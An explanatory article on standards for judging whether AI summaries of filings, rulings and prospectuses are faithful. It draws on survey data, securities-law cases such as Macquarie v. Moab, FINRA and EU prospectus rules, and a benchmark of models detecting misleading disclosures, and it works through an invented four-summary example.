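# Faithfulness standards for AI summaries of authoritative documents

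## What makes a summary faithful

A faithfulness standard is a rule for deciding whether a summary is true to its source document, the text that it condenses and that readers treat as the authority. Lawyers and editors had such rules long before computers could write. The rules matter more now because language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can summarise a company filing, a medical chart or a court ruling in seconds, and many people read the summary instead of the source.

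### Who reads AI summaries

In *How Investors are Using AI in the Decision-Making Process* (2026), a survey by the Center for Audit Quality, an American auditors' organisation, 41% of institutional investors reported regularly using AI on company filings such as 10-Ks and 10-Qs, the annual and quarterly reports that US public companies must file. *How Institutional Investors Are Using AI for Investment Decisions*, the law firm Cooley's digest of the same survey, reports that 58% use AI to summarise management's discussion of the results and the list of risk factors. The survey covered only 100 investors, so these percentages are rough.

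Small investors may behave differently. In *Interpreting the Stock Market Depends on How Well You Interact*, Li describes a study of 1.7 million stock-related queries on a large Chinese AI platform. Only 3.3% asked for a summary, which is a reason not to assume that everyone with a brokerage account is summarising filings. Still, 77.6% of the queries involved pulling information together, and an investor who asks why profits fell may receive a digest of the filing without asking for one.

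In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 28% of physicians reported using AI to summarize patients' charts, up from 12% in 2024, and 39% reported using AI summaries of medical research and standards of care, up from 13%.

American judges appear slower to use AI for summarising. Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) reports that more than 60% of the federal judges who answered a Northwestern University survey had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work. That figure covers every kind of use, and LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) breaks it down by task. It reports that 15.5% had used AI for document review and 7.3% for summarising text or audio.

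CanLII, a free database of Canadian law, publishes AI summaries of rulings and statutes that anyone can read. The Law Foundation of Ontario's *Leveraging AI for understanding the law* (2026) reports nearly 23 million visits in 2025 to the whole site, not just the summaries. According to Lexum's *AI-Powered Case Analysis Added on CanLII*, 121,000 Alberta decisions have AI analysis, 99% of the province's case law. Canadian Lawyer reports that one Canadian court lets its law clerks use these summaries to find their way around a case but forbids them to cite one directly, so the ruling remains the authority.

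### A fixed text that few readers open

A summary can be checked against one document, unlike most AI text. Checking a chatbot's account of the causes of the First World War requires a whole literature, while checking its summary of a ruling requires only the ruling. The source document also has legal force that a summary of it lacks, since a company is legally responsible for its filing and a judge's order binds the parties.

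Readers can check a summary against its source, but they may rarely do so. The best evidence comes from web search, where Google places AI-written answers called *AI Overviews* above its results, with links to the pages behind them. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) drew on a month of browsing data from 900 US adults and found that they clicked those links in only about 1% of visits. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu and Iqbal (2026) broke such answers into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of them. The credibility of the cited page made little difference to whether it supported the claim.

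People with money at stake presumably open the source more often than people doing everyday web searches. In the auditors' survey, 54% of investors said that they trust AI output but verify it, and another 33% said that they mostly or completely trust it. These figures are self-reported and don't show how often anyone went back to the filing. CanLII marks every summary as AI-generated and links it to the ruling, and a CanLII manager credits those links for users' trust. If readers follow the links at even roughly the rate seen in web search, some may trust the summaries because of links they never open.

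### Claims and omissions

The unit of checking is the claim, which is a single checkable statement in a summary. A short sentence can contain several claims. For example, "Revenue rose 12% to $560 million" contains a growth rate and a total, and either could be wrong on its own. A claim is unsupported if the source document contradicts it or does not back it up.

*Averaging Bias* (2026), a paper on how people grade summaries, includes a strict standard for how much support a summary needs from its source. The standard appears in instructions for an AI judge, a language model that compares a summary with its source and reports faults. A sentence passes only if the source directly supports or "trivially" entails every factual claim in it, and the judge must fail the sentence when in doubt.

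Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, give a more exact version in the notation of logic. Write *D* for the source document, *E* for knowledge of the outside world and *s* for a sentence of the summary. The symbol ⊨ means "logically implies", ⊭ means "does not imply", and ¬*s* is the denial of *s*. Their main categories are then:

- Supported: *D* ⊨ *s*. The document alone implies the sentence, whether in matching words or by inference.
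- Contradicting: *D* ⊨ ¬*s*. One model, summarising an article about a mixed martial arts champion's eighth defence of his belt, credited the eighth defence to the challenger.
- Fabricated: *D* implies neither *s* nor ¬*s*, and adding *E* does not help.
- Out-Dependent: *D* ⊭ *s*, but *D* and *E* together imply *s*.

In an example of the last category, a news article said that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth "green jacket" in 1986, and a model's summary said he had won the Masters Tournament six times. The claim is true, but only a reader who knows that the Masters winner receives a green jacket would find it in the article. Ding and Luo's team had two graduate students label 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries, and on average about 9% of a model's sentences fell into this category. About 6% of sentences from GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, were plainly unfaithful. The grey area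 was therefore about as large as the clear error rate, so a grader's decision about how to treat it can change a model's score considerably.

A summary can omit facts from its source in two ways, which the law treats very differently. A half-truth is a true statement that misleads because the text leaves out a fact the reader needs to understand it. Suppose a patient's record shows that she finished a course of penicillin and developed a severe rash on the last day. If the summary says only that "she completed a course of penicillin," a doctor who relies on it will think the drug is safe for her. A pure omission leaves out a fact without making any statement in the text misleading. If the summary covers only her knee operation and never mentions drugs, leaving out the rash is a pure omission.

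It would be a mistake to read "pure" as "harmless". The doctor with the knee summary is just as likely to prescribe penicillin.

Coverage measures both kinds of omission together, as the share of the source document's important facts that the summary keeps. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, call this completeness and score it separately from faithfulness, a word that researchers mostly reserve for the claims a summary does make. They listed the key facts in each of 150 documents and asked human annotators whether a reader could infer each fact from the summary. On the English documents, the three commercial models they tested averaged 87.2% for faithfulness and 52.5% for completeness. These 2024 models have long since been replaced, so the scores are out of date, but the gap shows that a summary can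 pass most checks on its claims and still omit about half of the key facts.

Coverage always depends on who or what decides which facts are essential. Min and colleagues took their categories of important information from human-written summaries, but a language model proposed the individual facts, and a vote among three models decided which to keep.

### Faithful to the source, or true about the world

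A faithful summary matches its source, even where the source is wrong. If a filing misprints a revenue figure, a faithful summary repeats the misprint. The summary is unfaithful if the model adds a fact from outside the filing, even a correct one.

Whether a grader checks summaries against the source alone or against outside knowledge can change whether human or model summaries score higher. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries by people with summaries by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five collections of documents. When claims were checked against outside knowledge, the human summaries scored higher on average under all four checking methods. When claims were checked against the source alone, the human summaries fell below the model average on one collection, which consisted of popular accounts of scientific papers.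 The task for that collection invited writers to explain technical terms, and the source-only test counted these helpful explanations as faults because they often weren't in the paper.

For an authoritative document, the source-only test still seems the right starting point. People who read a summary of a company's filing take each statement as something the company reported and must answer for. If the summary includes a true fact from a newspaper without labeling it, they will attribute that to the company too. However, lay readers also need help, and a plain-language summary of a ruling that never explained a legal term would be faithful but useless to many of CanLII's visitors. A writer can usually provide that help without misleading readers about the source by marking the explanation as an addition.

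### An invented filing and four summaries

Take an invented filing, from a company that does not exist. Its whole text is:

> Revenue rose 12%, from $500 million to $560 million, including $40 million from a one-time licence settlement. One customer provided 38% of revenue; its contract expires in March.

The 12% growth is the increase from $500 million to $560 million. The settlement will not recur, so an investor who wants to know how the ordinary business did would subtract its $40 million, which leaves $520 million and growth of 4%. The single customer accounts for 38% of the $560 million, or about $213 million. The four summaries of this filing below are also invented.

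- Summary A: "Revenue rose 21%." The filing contradicts this. Somebody, or some model, has swapped the digits.
- Summary B: "Revenue rose 12% because of new products." The growth figure is right, but nothing in the filing supports the cause.
- Summary C: "Revenue rose 12% to $560 million." Both claims are true, and the settlement is missing.
- Summary D: "Revenue rose 12% to $560 million. Without a one-time licence settlement, growth was 4%." The customer is missing.

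B shows why a claim's support in the source and its truth in the world need separate tests. Even if the company did launch new products that year and they sold well, the filing would not support the claim, and a reader would wrongly believe that the company had given that explanation in its filing. In the terms of Ding and colleagues, B is fabricated if no outside evidence supports it and Out-Dependent if some does, so choosing between the two labels requires looking beyond the filing.

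The 4% figure in D does not appear in the filing, but one subtraction and one division produce it from the filing's numbers, so the filing logically implies it. It is less clear whether this calculation is "trivial" enough for the strict judge in *Averaging Bias*, which is told to fail a sentence when in doubt.

Here too, coverage depends on the list of important facts. If the list consists of the growth, the settlement and the customer, D keeps two out of three. If the customer counts as two facts, its share of revenue and the date its contract expires, the same summary keeps two out of four.

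### Why a ban on omissions cannot work

C and D both leave things out, but a rule against all omissions would rule out summaries altogether. The filing has 28 words and C has six. Careful wording can shorten a text a little without losing information (a reader of C can recover the missing $500 million by dividing 560 by 1.12), but beyond that point a shorter text must drop something.

Making a summary longer does not reliably solve the problem either. The human summaries that Liu and colleagues collected were shorter relative to their sources than the models' summaries, yet readers rated them more informative. A good summary depends on choosing what to keep. The same team remarks, without testing it, that leaving out a single number from a financial filing can change how the filing is interpreted, and the $40 million settlement is such a number. The people who draft a document may also influence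 what a summary keeps. Some companies now write their filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down what executives would rather not highlight, according to Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026).

A workable standard therefore has to pick out the omissions that count, or else ignore omissions and look only at claims. There are four main candidates:

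- Every claim supported: the source document must back each claim in the summary, which a checker can test one claim at a time.
- No half-truths: no statement in the summary may mislead because of what the summary leaves out, a rule that US securities law limits to facts that are material, meaning substantially likely to matter to a reasonable investor.
- Key information included: the summary must contain the facts that a law, a profession or a grader has listed as important.
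- Same decision: a person who decides on the basis of the summary must decide as they would have done on the source document.

The four standards give different results in extreme cases. A blank page meets the first two because it makes no claims. It fails the third, but applying that standard leads to disputes over who writes the list. A copy of the whole filing meets all four standards but saves readers no time.

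The fourth requires a specific decision rather than a list. A summary fails if it causes a decision flip, meaning that someone decides differently after reading the summary than they would after reading the source document. The same summary can cause a flip for one reader and not for another. A journalist who wants to know whether revenue passed $550 million loses nothing by reading C, but a bank considering a five-year loan to the company might well want to know about March.

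## The US securities rule against half-truths

US securities law forbids half-truths under Rule 10b-5, which courts have interpreted for decades. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, wrote the rule to stop fraud in the buying and selling of securities. Part (b) forbids untrue statements of material fact. It also forbids leaving out a material fact "necessary in order to make the statements made ... not misleading", and courts must judge those statements "in the light of the circumstances under which they were made".

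Appeals courts disagreed about whether a company could break this rule by silence alone when another regulation required it to speak. The U.S. Supreme Court settled the question in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024).

### The fuel oil and the sulphur limit

Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation owned a subsidiary that stored liquids in tanks for other companies. One was No. 6 fuel oil, a heavy refining residue that big ships burned. It typically contains close to 3% sulphur. In 2016 the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations body that regulates shipping, formally adopted a 0.5% limit on sulphur in ships' fuel, to take effect by the start of 2020.

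Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less of the subsidiary's storage, partly because the market for No. 6 fuel oil was in structural decline. The share price fell about 41%, from $63.62 to $37.41.

Moab Partners, an institutional investor, sued for fraud. The sulphur limit was public knowledge, so Moab's complaint was mainly about Macquarie's exposure to it. Moab alleged that No. 6 fuel oil accounted for more than 40% of the subsidiary's storage capacity and that Macquarie had concealed this.

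The *Appendix* filed with Macquarie's petition to the Supreme Court contains opposite rulings from two lower courts. In 2021 the trial judge, Vernon Broderick, dismissed the case. Moab had pointed to remarks such as an executive's description of the business as "boringly predictable", and Broderick found them too vague to mislead anyone about fuel oil. He wrote that a statement can be a half-truth only if it and the missing fact share "a reasonable level of specificity". He contrasted the case with an earlier one about JinkoSolar, which had described its pollution-control equipment and environmental teams in detail without revealing that they were failing to prevent serious pollution.

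The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, reversed Broderick's decision in December 2022 on two separate grounds. The first was Item 303, an SEC regulation that requires companies to describe known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their revenue or income. The appeals court held that breaking Item 303 could support a fraud claim even if nothing the company had said was misleading. The second ground was a half-truth. Macquarie had chosen to speak about its customers, so it had to include the material facts about them. (Moab alleged that they included speculative traders who move in and out of the market.)

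### Half-truths but not pure omissions

The Supreme Court took up only the first ground, and all nine justices rejected it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's opinion relies on the words "statements made". A court must find a statement before it can ask whether a missing fact makes that statement misleading. If a company never files the required discussion of its results, there is no statement for the missing facts to make misleading, so the company has not breached Rule 10b-5(b).

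Sotomayor illustrated a half-truth with an example from contract law, in which a seller of land tells the buyer that two new roads may run nearby but doesn't mention a possible third road that would cut the property in half. The opinion also compares a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert.

Sotomayor found further support in Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which applies to registration statements, the documents that companies file before offering securities to the public. Like Rule 10b-5(b), Section 11 creates liability for false statements and half-truths. It also creates liability for omitting a material fact "required to be stated therein", so a company is liable if it says nothing on a subject that the law required it to address. Rule 10b-5(b) has no such words, and the Court declined to read them into the rule.

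Moab and the US government replied, reasonably, that investors know companies must report known trends, so an investor who reads a report that mentions no trend will conclude that there isn't one. The Court answered that this argument would turn every omission of a required fact into a half-truth and make Section 11's extra words redundant. It added that the SEC can still enforce Item 303 directly.

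That answer concerns how two legal texts fit together. It doesn't show that Moab was wrong about readers, so someone designing a standard for summaries can still accept Moab's point. A person who asks for the key points of a filing probably does assume that if the summary doesn't mention a subject, the filing contained nothing important about it.

In a footnote, the Court declined to decide what counts as "statements made", when a statement misleads as a half-truth, or whether parts (a) and (c) of Rule 10b-5, which forbid deceptive schemes and practices, cover pure omissions.

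The case then went back to the Second Circuit, which in *City of Riviera Beach Gen. Emps. Ret. Sys. v. Macquarie Infrastructure Corp* (2024) upheld the dismissal of the claims based on pure omission but let the half-truth claims go ahead, along with those under Section 11 and under parts (a) and (c). The order does not set a precedent, and it decided only that Moab's allegations were sufficient to proceed, not that they were true. Moab's claim about Macquarie's silence on its fuel-oil business failed as a pure-omission claim but survived as a half-truth claim once Moab tied that silence to things the company had said. Whether an omission is "pure" therefore depends on the surrounding text as well as on the missing fact.

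### Which facts are material

The rule applies only to material facts. The Supreme Court defined the term in TSC Industries v. Northway (1976), a case about documents sent to shareholders before a vote. The lower court had counted a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The justices thought this bar too low because companies afraid of lawsuits would bury shareholders in trivia. They required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important. In the Court's other wording of the test, which Broderick applied in Moab's case, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably see it as having "significantly altered" the "total mix" of available information.

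Basic v. Levinson (1988) brought the TSC definition into Rule 10b-5 and dealt with events that may never happen. The company, Basic, had publicly denied being in merger talks while it was holding them. The Court held that the importance of such an event depends on how likely it is and how large it would be for the company as a whole. Lawyers call this the probability-magnitude test, and one can sketch it as a product:

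expected effect = probability × magnitude

A 5% chance of losing half the business can therefore matter more than a near-certain loss of one small contract. But courts use judgment to weigh an event's probability and magnitude, and there is no numerical threshold for materiality.

In Omnicare v. Laborers District Council (2015), the Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead investors through what it leaves out. It wrote that "literal accuracy is not enough", a line Sotomayor quoted in Macquarie. Omnicare, a pharmacy company serving nursing homes, had said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were lawful. An investor who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" in context expects some real basis for the belief, such as advice from a lawyer, and would be misled if the company had never asked one. The case arose under Section 11, whose half-truth wording closely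 resembles that of Rule 10b-5(b).

Omnicare also protects speakers, because a reasonable investor reads the whole document, including its hedges and disclaimers, and doesn't expect a company to mention every fact that counts against its opinion. But a hedge has to address the problem left out. Macquarie had warned investors about "changes in government regulations", and the Second Circuit held that this generic language did not cure the omissions. By the same reasoning, a warning under an AI summary that AI can make mistakes would not alert a reader to a particular settlement the summary had left out.

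### Turning the rule into a check

The cases suggest a procedure for checking a summary against its source document:

1. List the statements that the summary makes.
2. For each statement, ask what a reasonable reader would come to believe.
3. Search the source document for facts that would change that belief.
4. Ask whether those facts are material.

A checker who works only from the claims in a summary can easily stop after comparing each one with the source. A true sentence can start to look misleading at the second step of this procedure, which also takes the most judgment because the checker has to imagine a reader.

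Summary C of the invented filing reads "Revenue rose 12% to $560 million". Both figures are correct, and a reasonable investor would infer that the company's business had grown by about 12%. But C omits the filing's disclosure that $40 million of the $60 million increase came from a one-time licence settlement. The difference between 12% growth and the underlying 4% would almost certainly matter to any investor, so C is very likely a half-truth.

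C would probably pass Broderick's stricter test as a half-truth too. The statement is a precise figure, and the missing fact is a part of that same figure. The remaining doubt comes from the law itself, since the Supreme Court has not spelled out when a statement misleads in this way. (Summary B, which credits the 12% to new products, has the same problem in a worse form. It leaves out the settlement and offers a different explanation in its place.)

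Summary D adds that growth without the settlement was 4%, which gives a reader a fair idea of how last year went. D omits that one customer provided 38% of revenue under a contract that expires in March. That fact would change the reader's view of next year rather than of the growth figures, and D contains no statement about customers or next year. So on the most natural reading, this is a pure omission, and a checker following the four steps would pass D at the third.

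Even so, the customer is probably material. If the chance of losing its $213 million a year is only 10%, the expected loss is about $21 million, slightly more than the $20 million by which the ordinary business grew. The filing gives no probability, and renewal may be close to certain, but an investor would still want to know about the contract. But the Second Circuit has long held that a company need not disclose a fact "merely because a reasonable investor would very much like to know" it.

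One could still argue that D is a half-truth, because the Second Circuit has also written that a company that speaks on a topic must tell the whole truth about it. If D's topic is "revenue", the whole truth includes a customer who supplies more than a third of that revenue. Broderick warned against reading the duty so broadly, since almost any fact about a company bears on its revenue. The narrower reading seems better for summaries, because the broad one would bring back the impossible ban on all omissions.

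Small changes to D would alter the verdict. If D added "The company sells to several large customers", leaving out the 38% would make that statement a half-truth. A heading such as "Everything investors need to know" would be worse, because it would be a false statement about the summary itself. The heading "Key points" is a less clear case. A reader could reasonably take it as a promise that nothing important is missing, but that is close to the argument that Moab lost.

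D as written complies with the rule even though it leaves out the fact most likely to worry a lender. Only a duty to include key information, like the one Section 11 enforces for registration statements, would require D to mention the customer.

### What changes when the text is a summary

Courts developed these tests for companies speaking about themselves, and two parts need adjusting for summaries.

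The "total mix" is the harder of the two. The $40 million settlement is missing from C but appears in the public filing, so a company that published C could argue that the fact was already part of the total mix of information and that C misled nobody. Applied strictly, that argument would excuse nearly every half-truth in a summary of a public document, because the missing fact is by definition in the source. The argument works only if investors, or at least the market as a whole, have read the filing. Many readers of a summary haven't read the source, if they open it as rarely as people did in the browsing study of Google's AI answers. A standard for summaries should therefore count only what the reader is likely to see, which is usually the summary alone.

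The other adjustment is to compare the statement only with the source document, whereas Rule 10b-5(b) covers statements that are untrue or misleading given the facts of the world. This makes a summary much easier to check. Anyone can compare C with the filing in a minute, but Moab needed a lawsuit to argue about what Macquarie's executives knew.

Securities law also requires several things that a test of quality doesn't need. A private plaintiff must show that the defendant acted with intent to deceive or with recklessness, that the statement was connected with buying or selling securities, and that relying on it caused a loss. Ordinary carelessness isn't enough, because recklessness here means "a state of mind approximating actual intent", a phrase Broderick quoted. These conditions limit who can be sued and for what, but a reader of C gets the wrong idea about the company's growth whether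 the writer was dishonest, careless or a language model with no intentions that a court would recognise.

### Who is bound when software writes the summary

Legal responsibility under Rule 10b-5(b) depends in part on who made the statement. In Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders (2011), the Supreme Court held that the "maker" of a statement is the person or entity with ultimate authority over its content and whether to communicate it. The Court compared this to a speech, whose maker is the person who delivers it, even if a speechwriter wrote every word.

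The issuer, meaning the company whose shares are at stake, is the easiest case. If it posts an AI summary of its results on its own website, the company has made the statement, and the software is in the speechwriter's position. Intent is a separate question. Courts may infer recklessness when a defendant knew or had access to information suggesting that its public statements were wrong, and a company has access to its own accounts. An executive who read and approved summary C, knowing about the settlement, would struggle to deny recklessness. If nobody at the company read C before it went online, a court might find recklessness or only negligence, which is not enough.

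US broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, face a stricter rule from the industry body that oversees them, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA Rule 2210 requires their communications with the public to be fair and balanced, and forbids them to omit a material fact if the omission would make the communication misleading in context. The ban on omissions is close to the half-truth ban in Rule 10b-5(b), but FINRA does not have to prove intent or recklessness, or that anyone traded on the statement. A broker that sent summary C to its clients could therefore break Rule 2210 through carelessness alone.

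FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) states that the content standards of Rule 2210 apply whether a person or a technology tool generates the communication. The requirements for review and record-keeping depend on the audience. Plyler (2025) explains in *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* that a chatbot's output may count as correspondence, a retail communication or an institutional communication. Under Rule 2210, a message to 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days is correspondence, and one to more than 25 is a retail communication. An answer written for a single client would therefore normally be correspondence, but the same text on a public web page would be a retail communication.

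FINRA's *GenAI*, guidance published in December 2025, lists "Summarization and Information Extraction" as the top use of generative AI among the firms FINRA oversees. It advises firms to consider storing prompts and outputs, recording which model version they used, and having people check outputs regularly. Under accuracy and bias, it describes hallucinations, in which a model presents inaccurate or misleading information as fact, and skewed outputs. It does not name the omission of an important fact as a separate risk. A firm that based its checks only on this guidance could therefore look for invented facts and miss summary C, which contains none but would still be subject to Rule 2210.

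Much of this summarising may also fall outside Rule 2210. FINRA found that firms were using generative AI mainly to make internal work more efficient, and an analyst's private summary of a filing is not a communication with the public. FINRA's separate supervision rule may still apply to how the firm uses generative AI.

The outside chatbot is the hardest case. Suppose an investor pastes the invented filing into a general-purpose chatbot, receives summary C and buys shares. The company that runs the chatbot is neither the issuer nor, usually, a broker-dealer. Nobody there has seen the filing or chosen the words, so intent and recklessness would be very difficult to prove. It is also unclear whether the company "made" the statement, since no person approved it but the company has more control than anyone else over the system that produced it. In Lorenzo v. SEC (2019), the Supreme Court extended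 liability to people who knowingly spread someone else's false statement, but this also requires intent to deceive.

Rule 10b-5 therefore may not bind the chatbot company. It does bind a person who asks a chatbot for a misleading summary and posts it to push up a share price, just as if they had written it themselves. But the rule probably gives little protection to investors who run filings through a chatbot for their own use, as many in the auditors' survey may do. A company that a chatbot misdescribes might sue for defamation instead.

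### Can models spot a misleading disclosure?

An AI judge could in principle carry out the four steps on thousands of summaries, if it can recognise a half-truth. The closest evidence is discouraging, although it comes from a harder task. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 294 passages from the filings of 84 companies involved in SEC enforcement cases over accounting and auditing. The models were asked whether each passage created a misleading impression. All 294 passages did, according to labels based on the enforcement record or on later corrections by the companies.

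The best model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen with step-by-step reasoning, flagged 24.5% of the passages (72). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 flagged 4.1% (12). The set contained no honest passages, so a program that answered "misleading" every time would have scored 100%. The test therefore did not measure false alarms or how well the models could tell misleading passages from honest ones.

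In one passage, the Tribune Company, a newspaper and broadcasting group, reported that revenue had risen 2%, or $131 million, because of improvements in publishing, broadcasting and other businesses. The passage did not mention circulation, although two of the group's newspapers had been inflating their circulation figures. A DeepSeek model judged the passage not misleading. The enforcement record supports Liu, He and colleagues in counting this as an error, but a careful human reader with only those lines would probably have given the same answer.

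In another passage, MQ Associates reported that its number of centres had grown more slowly than the revenue of its market. GPT-5.5 treated this admission as a sign of balanced disclosure and cleared the passage, but the company had overstated its revenue and the money customers owed it. Both models flagged a passage from a bank, Premier Financial Bancorp, but for the wrong reason. They noted that its $62 million in total assets was inconsistent with $332 million in loans, a mismatch that may come from a garbled figure. The actual misconduct involved fictitious loans and hidden losses.

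Liu, He and colleagues call the main weakness "omission blindness," meaning that the models look for false assertions but not for missing information. The models' explanations fit that description. However, the models saw only the passage, while the labels drew on evidence outside it, so the test cannot distinguish omission blindness from a lack of information. Some passages also contained fragments of tables of contents, which probably made the task harder.

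Another task in the same benchmark gave the models more information. For each of 34 cases, they saw the original figures, the corrected figures and management's explanation of the company's performance, and had to decide whether the explanation was right. Every model rejected at least 97% of the explanations. But here too every explanation was wrong, so always answering "incorrect" would have earned full marks, and the models often failed to identify the real accounting problem. The contrast between the two tasks is only weak evidence that models do better when shown the contradicting facts, because the tasks asked different questions.

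Checking a summary is more like the second task. An AI judge that compares C with the invented filing is given the settlement and only has to recognize why it matters. The low scores on the misleading passages are therefore a poor predictor of how such a judge would perform. But they are a reason to always give an AI judge the source document when asking it whether a summary is misleading.

Even a judge who has the source can check a summary only against what the source contains. An accurate summary of Tribune's passage would report the 2% rise and the company's explanation for it. It would pass every check against the passage but still mislead readers as the original did.

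## Prospectus summaries and other summaries the law requires

The half-truth rule lets summary D leave out the customer because D makes no statement about customers. Some laws close this gap by listing what a summary must contain. The most detailed example is the summary at the front of a European prospectus, the document that a company must normally publish before offering shares or bonds to the public in the European Union or listing them on a regulated market there. The rules are in *Regulation (EU) 2017/1129* (2017), known as the Prospectus Regulation, which the Listing Act of 2024 amended.

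### Seven pages and fifteen risks

Article 7 of the regulation requires a summary with "the key information that investors need" to understand the company, the securities and the risks of both. The summary can normally fill at most seven sides of A4 paper, and its language must be clear and non-technical. The content must be "accurate, fair and clear", must not mislead, and must be consistent with the rest of the prospectus. It has four sections, in this order:

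- An introduction with warnings.
- Key information on the company, including its main activities, major shareholders, directors and auditors, its financial figures for each year covered, and the most material risks specific to it.
- Key information on the securities, including the rights they carry, where they rank if the company becomes insolvent, and their own main risks.
- Key information on the offer, including the timetable, the costs charged to investors, the use of the money and the most material conflicts of interest.

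The regulation supplies the sub-headings, most of which are questions, such as "What are the key risks that are specific to the issuer?"

The whole summary can include no more than 15 risk factors, counting those of the company, the securities and any guarantor together, so a company with 40 serious risks has to choose among them. Article 16 requires companies to judge each risk by its probability and the expected size of the harm, the same two quantities that the US Supreme Court used in Basic v. Levinson. It also bans risk factors that are generic or serve only as disclaimers.

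The introduction must also warn investors that the summary is only an introduction to the prospectus, that they should base any decision on the prospectus as a whole and, where it applies, that they could lose all their money. It must explain when they can sue over the summary.

Article 7 forbids cross-references in the summary to other parts of the prospectus, so a company can't write "for our largest customers, see page 212" and treat the subject as covered.

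The Listing Act kept the limits of seven pages and 15 risks and the requirement that the summary be "accurate, fair and clear". All three appear in the earlier text of Article 7 on the website of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator. The act mostly changed the layout and a few items of content. The order of the sections and of the items within them is now compulsory, and companies may use charts, graphs and tables. A company that has identified environmental issues as a material risk must say so among the warnings. According to the law firm Linklaters' briefing *ESMA Final Report on amendments to EU Prospectus regime* (2025), the act entered into force on 4 December 2024, but many of its provisions apply only from 5 June 2026.

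The act changed prospectuses more than their summaries. A prospectus for shares can now have at most 300 pages, not counting the summary. For shares, the limit is 50 pages in a new short form for companies whose securities already trade, and 75 pages in another mainly for smaller companies. All three can still have a summary of up to seven pages. That is about a seventh of the lowest page limit and less than a fortieth of the highest, so the summary limit seems to reflect how much an investor will read rather than how much there is to summarise.

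### Does the full prospectus excuse the summary?

Under Article 11, a prospectus must name the people or companies responsible for it. They must declare that, to the best of their knowledge, it matches the facts and "makes no omission likely to affect its import". But Article 11 also gives the summary special protection. Nobody is liable to investors on the basis of the summary alone unless, "when read together with the other parts of the prospectus", it

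- is misleading, inaccurate or inconsistent, or
- does not provide key information to help investors who are considering whether to invest.

The second ground has no counterpart in Rule 10b-5(b). It can make a company liable for a pure omission.

The words "read together" are harder to interpret because they could call for either of two tests. A court could compare the summary with the full prospectus and ask whether the summary misrepresents it. Or it could ask whether an investor who had read both would still have been misled. Summary C of the invented filing, which reports 12% growth without mentioning the one-time settlement, fails the first test but passes the second, because anyone who had also read the filing would know about the settlement.

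Treating the prospectus as a cure makes the second ground almost useless. If a court always adds the full text to the summary, the summary can never lack key information that the prospectus contains. The ground would apply only when the prospectus also lacked the information, and an investor could then sue over the prospectus alone. This is a good reason to treat the prospectus as a yardstick instead. But "read together" most naturally means reading both texts as one, so a company would have a reasonable argument for treating the prospectus as a cure.

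There are also practical reasons for the cure. Seven pages cannot hold every qualification from a 300-page document. If investors could sue over each missing one, lawyers would try to include them all, and readers would struggle to find the important facts. The summary can use terms such as "adjusted profit" without explaining them because the body of the prospectus defines them. Investors who have read the compulsory warnings have also had fair notice that the summary is incomplete.

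But this defence assumes that investors open the prospectus, and lawmakers require summaries largely because many investors won't read the whole thing. Even if 30% of investors opened it, thirty times the 1% click rate in the browsing study of Google's AI answers, most would still decide without opening it. The defence protects the company most when the investor has read only the summary.

EU law has a different liability rule for key information documents, the sheets of up to three pages that retail investors receive before they buy packaged products such as structured notes. Regulation (EU) No 1286/2014 describes the sheet as a stand-alone document. The firm that makes the product can be liable on the basis of the sheet alone if it is misleading, inaccurate, or inconsistent with the binding contract documents or with the regulation's list of required content. The rule compares the sheet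 with the contract but does not mention reading the two together. This seems the better model for any summary that most readers won't read past. A company may also put most of the sheet's content into its prospectus summary, which may then be three pages longer.

### One rule, many national laws

Article 11 sets out what national liability laws must achieve, but governments write those laws themselves. In ESMA's *Technical advice concerning civil prospectus liability* (2025), 25 countries report that they require negligence, while five apply strict liability, which requires no fault. Some countries appear in both groups because they use different standards for different breaches.

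The degree of negligence required for liability varies by country. ESMA's *Civil liability regimes in EEA Member States* (2025), a companion volume of replies from national regulators, describes an Austrian law under which even slight negligence makes the company liable. In Germany, a defendant avoids liability for an error by proving that it did not know about the error and that its ignorance was not due to gross negligence. If an employee left a major customer out of a summary through slight carelessness and a reviewer failed to notice, an Austrian investor might recover the loss where a German one could not. Both countries' laws are still stricter with companies than Rule 10b-5, which requires at least recklessness.

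Countries also differ on what an investor must prove. Austrian courts expect investors to show that they relied on a specific error, although they also consider the overall picture the prospectus gives. Belgian law presumes that a misleading prospectus caused the loss if the error could have created a positive mood in the market or raised the purchase price. The company must then prove another cause.

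Germany's reply in the ESMA volume misstates one of the defences open to a company. It lists as a defence that a claim is based solely on the summary, "but only if" the summary is misleading or lacks key information. Read literally, this protects a company only when its summary is bad, the reverse of Article 11. The German statute uses "es sei denn", meaning "unless". The error probably did no harm, because ESMA warns readers to rely on the volume only for a high-level comparison. It is still a clear example of an unsupported claim in a summary of a law, and a reader who did not know the statute or Article 11 could easily miss it.

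ESMA advised the European Commission to leave Article 11 as it is. Of the 20 respondents to its call for evidence, eight generally wanted changes, and 11 said differences between national liability laws were not the main obstacle to selling securities across borders.

### Three American approaches

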